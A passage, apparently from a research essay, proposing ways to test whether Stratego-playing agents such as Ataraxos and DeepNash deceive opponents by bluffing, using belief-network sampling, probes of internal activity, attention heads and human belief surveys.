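Ataraxos's belief network, which predicts hidden pieces, could be used to test this. An experimenter would show it the position from the opponent's side just before a Scout begins to chase, and again a few moves later. Each time, the network would draw perhaps 1,000 complete arrangements, and the experimenter would count how often the piece is a Scout. If the share falls from 15 per cent to 4, the chase has moved the estimate away from the truth, which counts as deception when the prior is the baseline. If the share stays at 15 per cent, the piece has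 only remained hidden.

The experimenter should look at chases by weak pieces separately. In games like those the network trained on, its guesses should be correct about as often as its probabilities imply. The guesses should therefore become more accurate on average across all chases, including those by real 10s, as the opponent's credence does in the one-bet poker game.

This method measures what an observer could infer, which may differ from what a particular opponent thinks. The belief network learned only from Ataraxos's games against itself, so its estimates reflect how often Ataraxos bluffs. A person who thinks nobody would risk a Scout that way would be far more certain than the network that the piece was a 10, while someone who had lost several games to such tricks might be less certain. An experimenter who used the network to judge DeepNash's chase would be treating the move as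 though Ataraxos had made it.

Sokota and colleagues prepared the network for unfamiliar opponents by training it with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout should help the network make sensible guesses in positions that only people reach, but it can't teach the network what people believe.

Even when a copy of Ataraxos plays the opponent, the belief network's guesses only partly determine the copy's moves. The move network proposes moves, and the search then uses the guesses to adjust those proposals. The move network may have learned to retreat from chasing pieces without representing the chance that they are 10s. An experimenter could train a small network to read those pieces' ranks from the move network's memory or internal activity, as Baker and colleagues did with hidden boxes, and then check whether changing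 that activity changes the moves.

A test might start from an attention head, a part of the network that determines which inputs to combine. Straka and colleagues found that one of the 56 heads in their Generals.io agent seems to track where the enemy base might be. After the two sides had met but before the agent had seen the base, this head concentrated on the correct block of nine squares in 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. If a feint reliably drew the head towards the wrong part of the map, that would look like a false belief about the base. But Straka and colleagues haven't shown that the agent uses this head to choose its moves, and a feint may be meant to mislead about an army rather than a base.

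An experimenter can ask human opponents what they believe. Liu and colleagues stopped each route at fixed points and had people estimate the chance of every destination. A Stratego player could similarly estimate the chance of each rank for a chasing piece, ideally with a small payment for accuracy. The experimenter would also have to ask about other pieces, at moments when nothing suspicious was happening, because asking about only one piece would warn the player.
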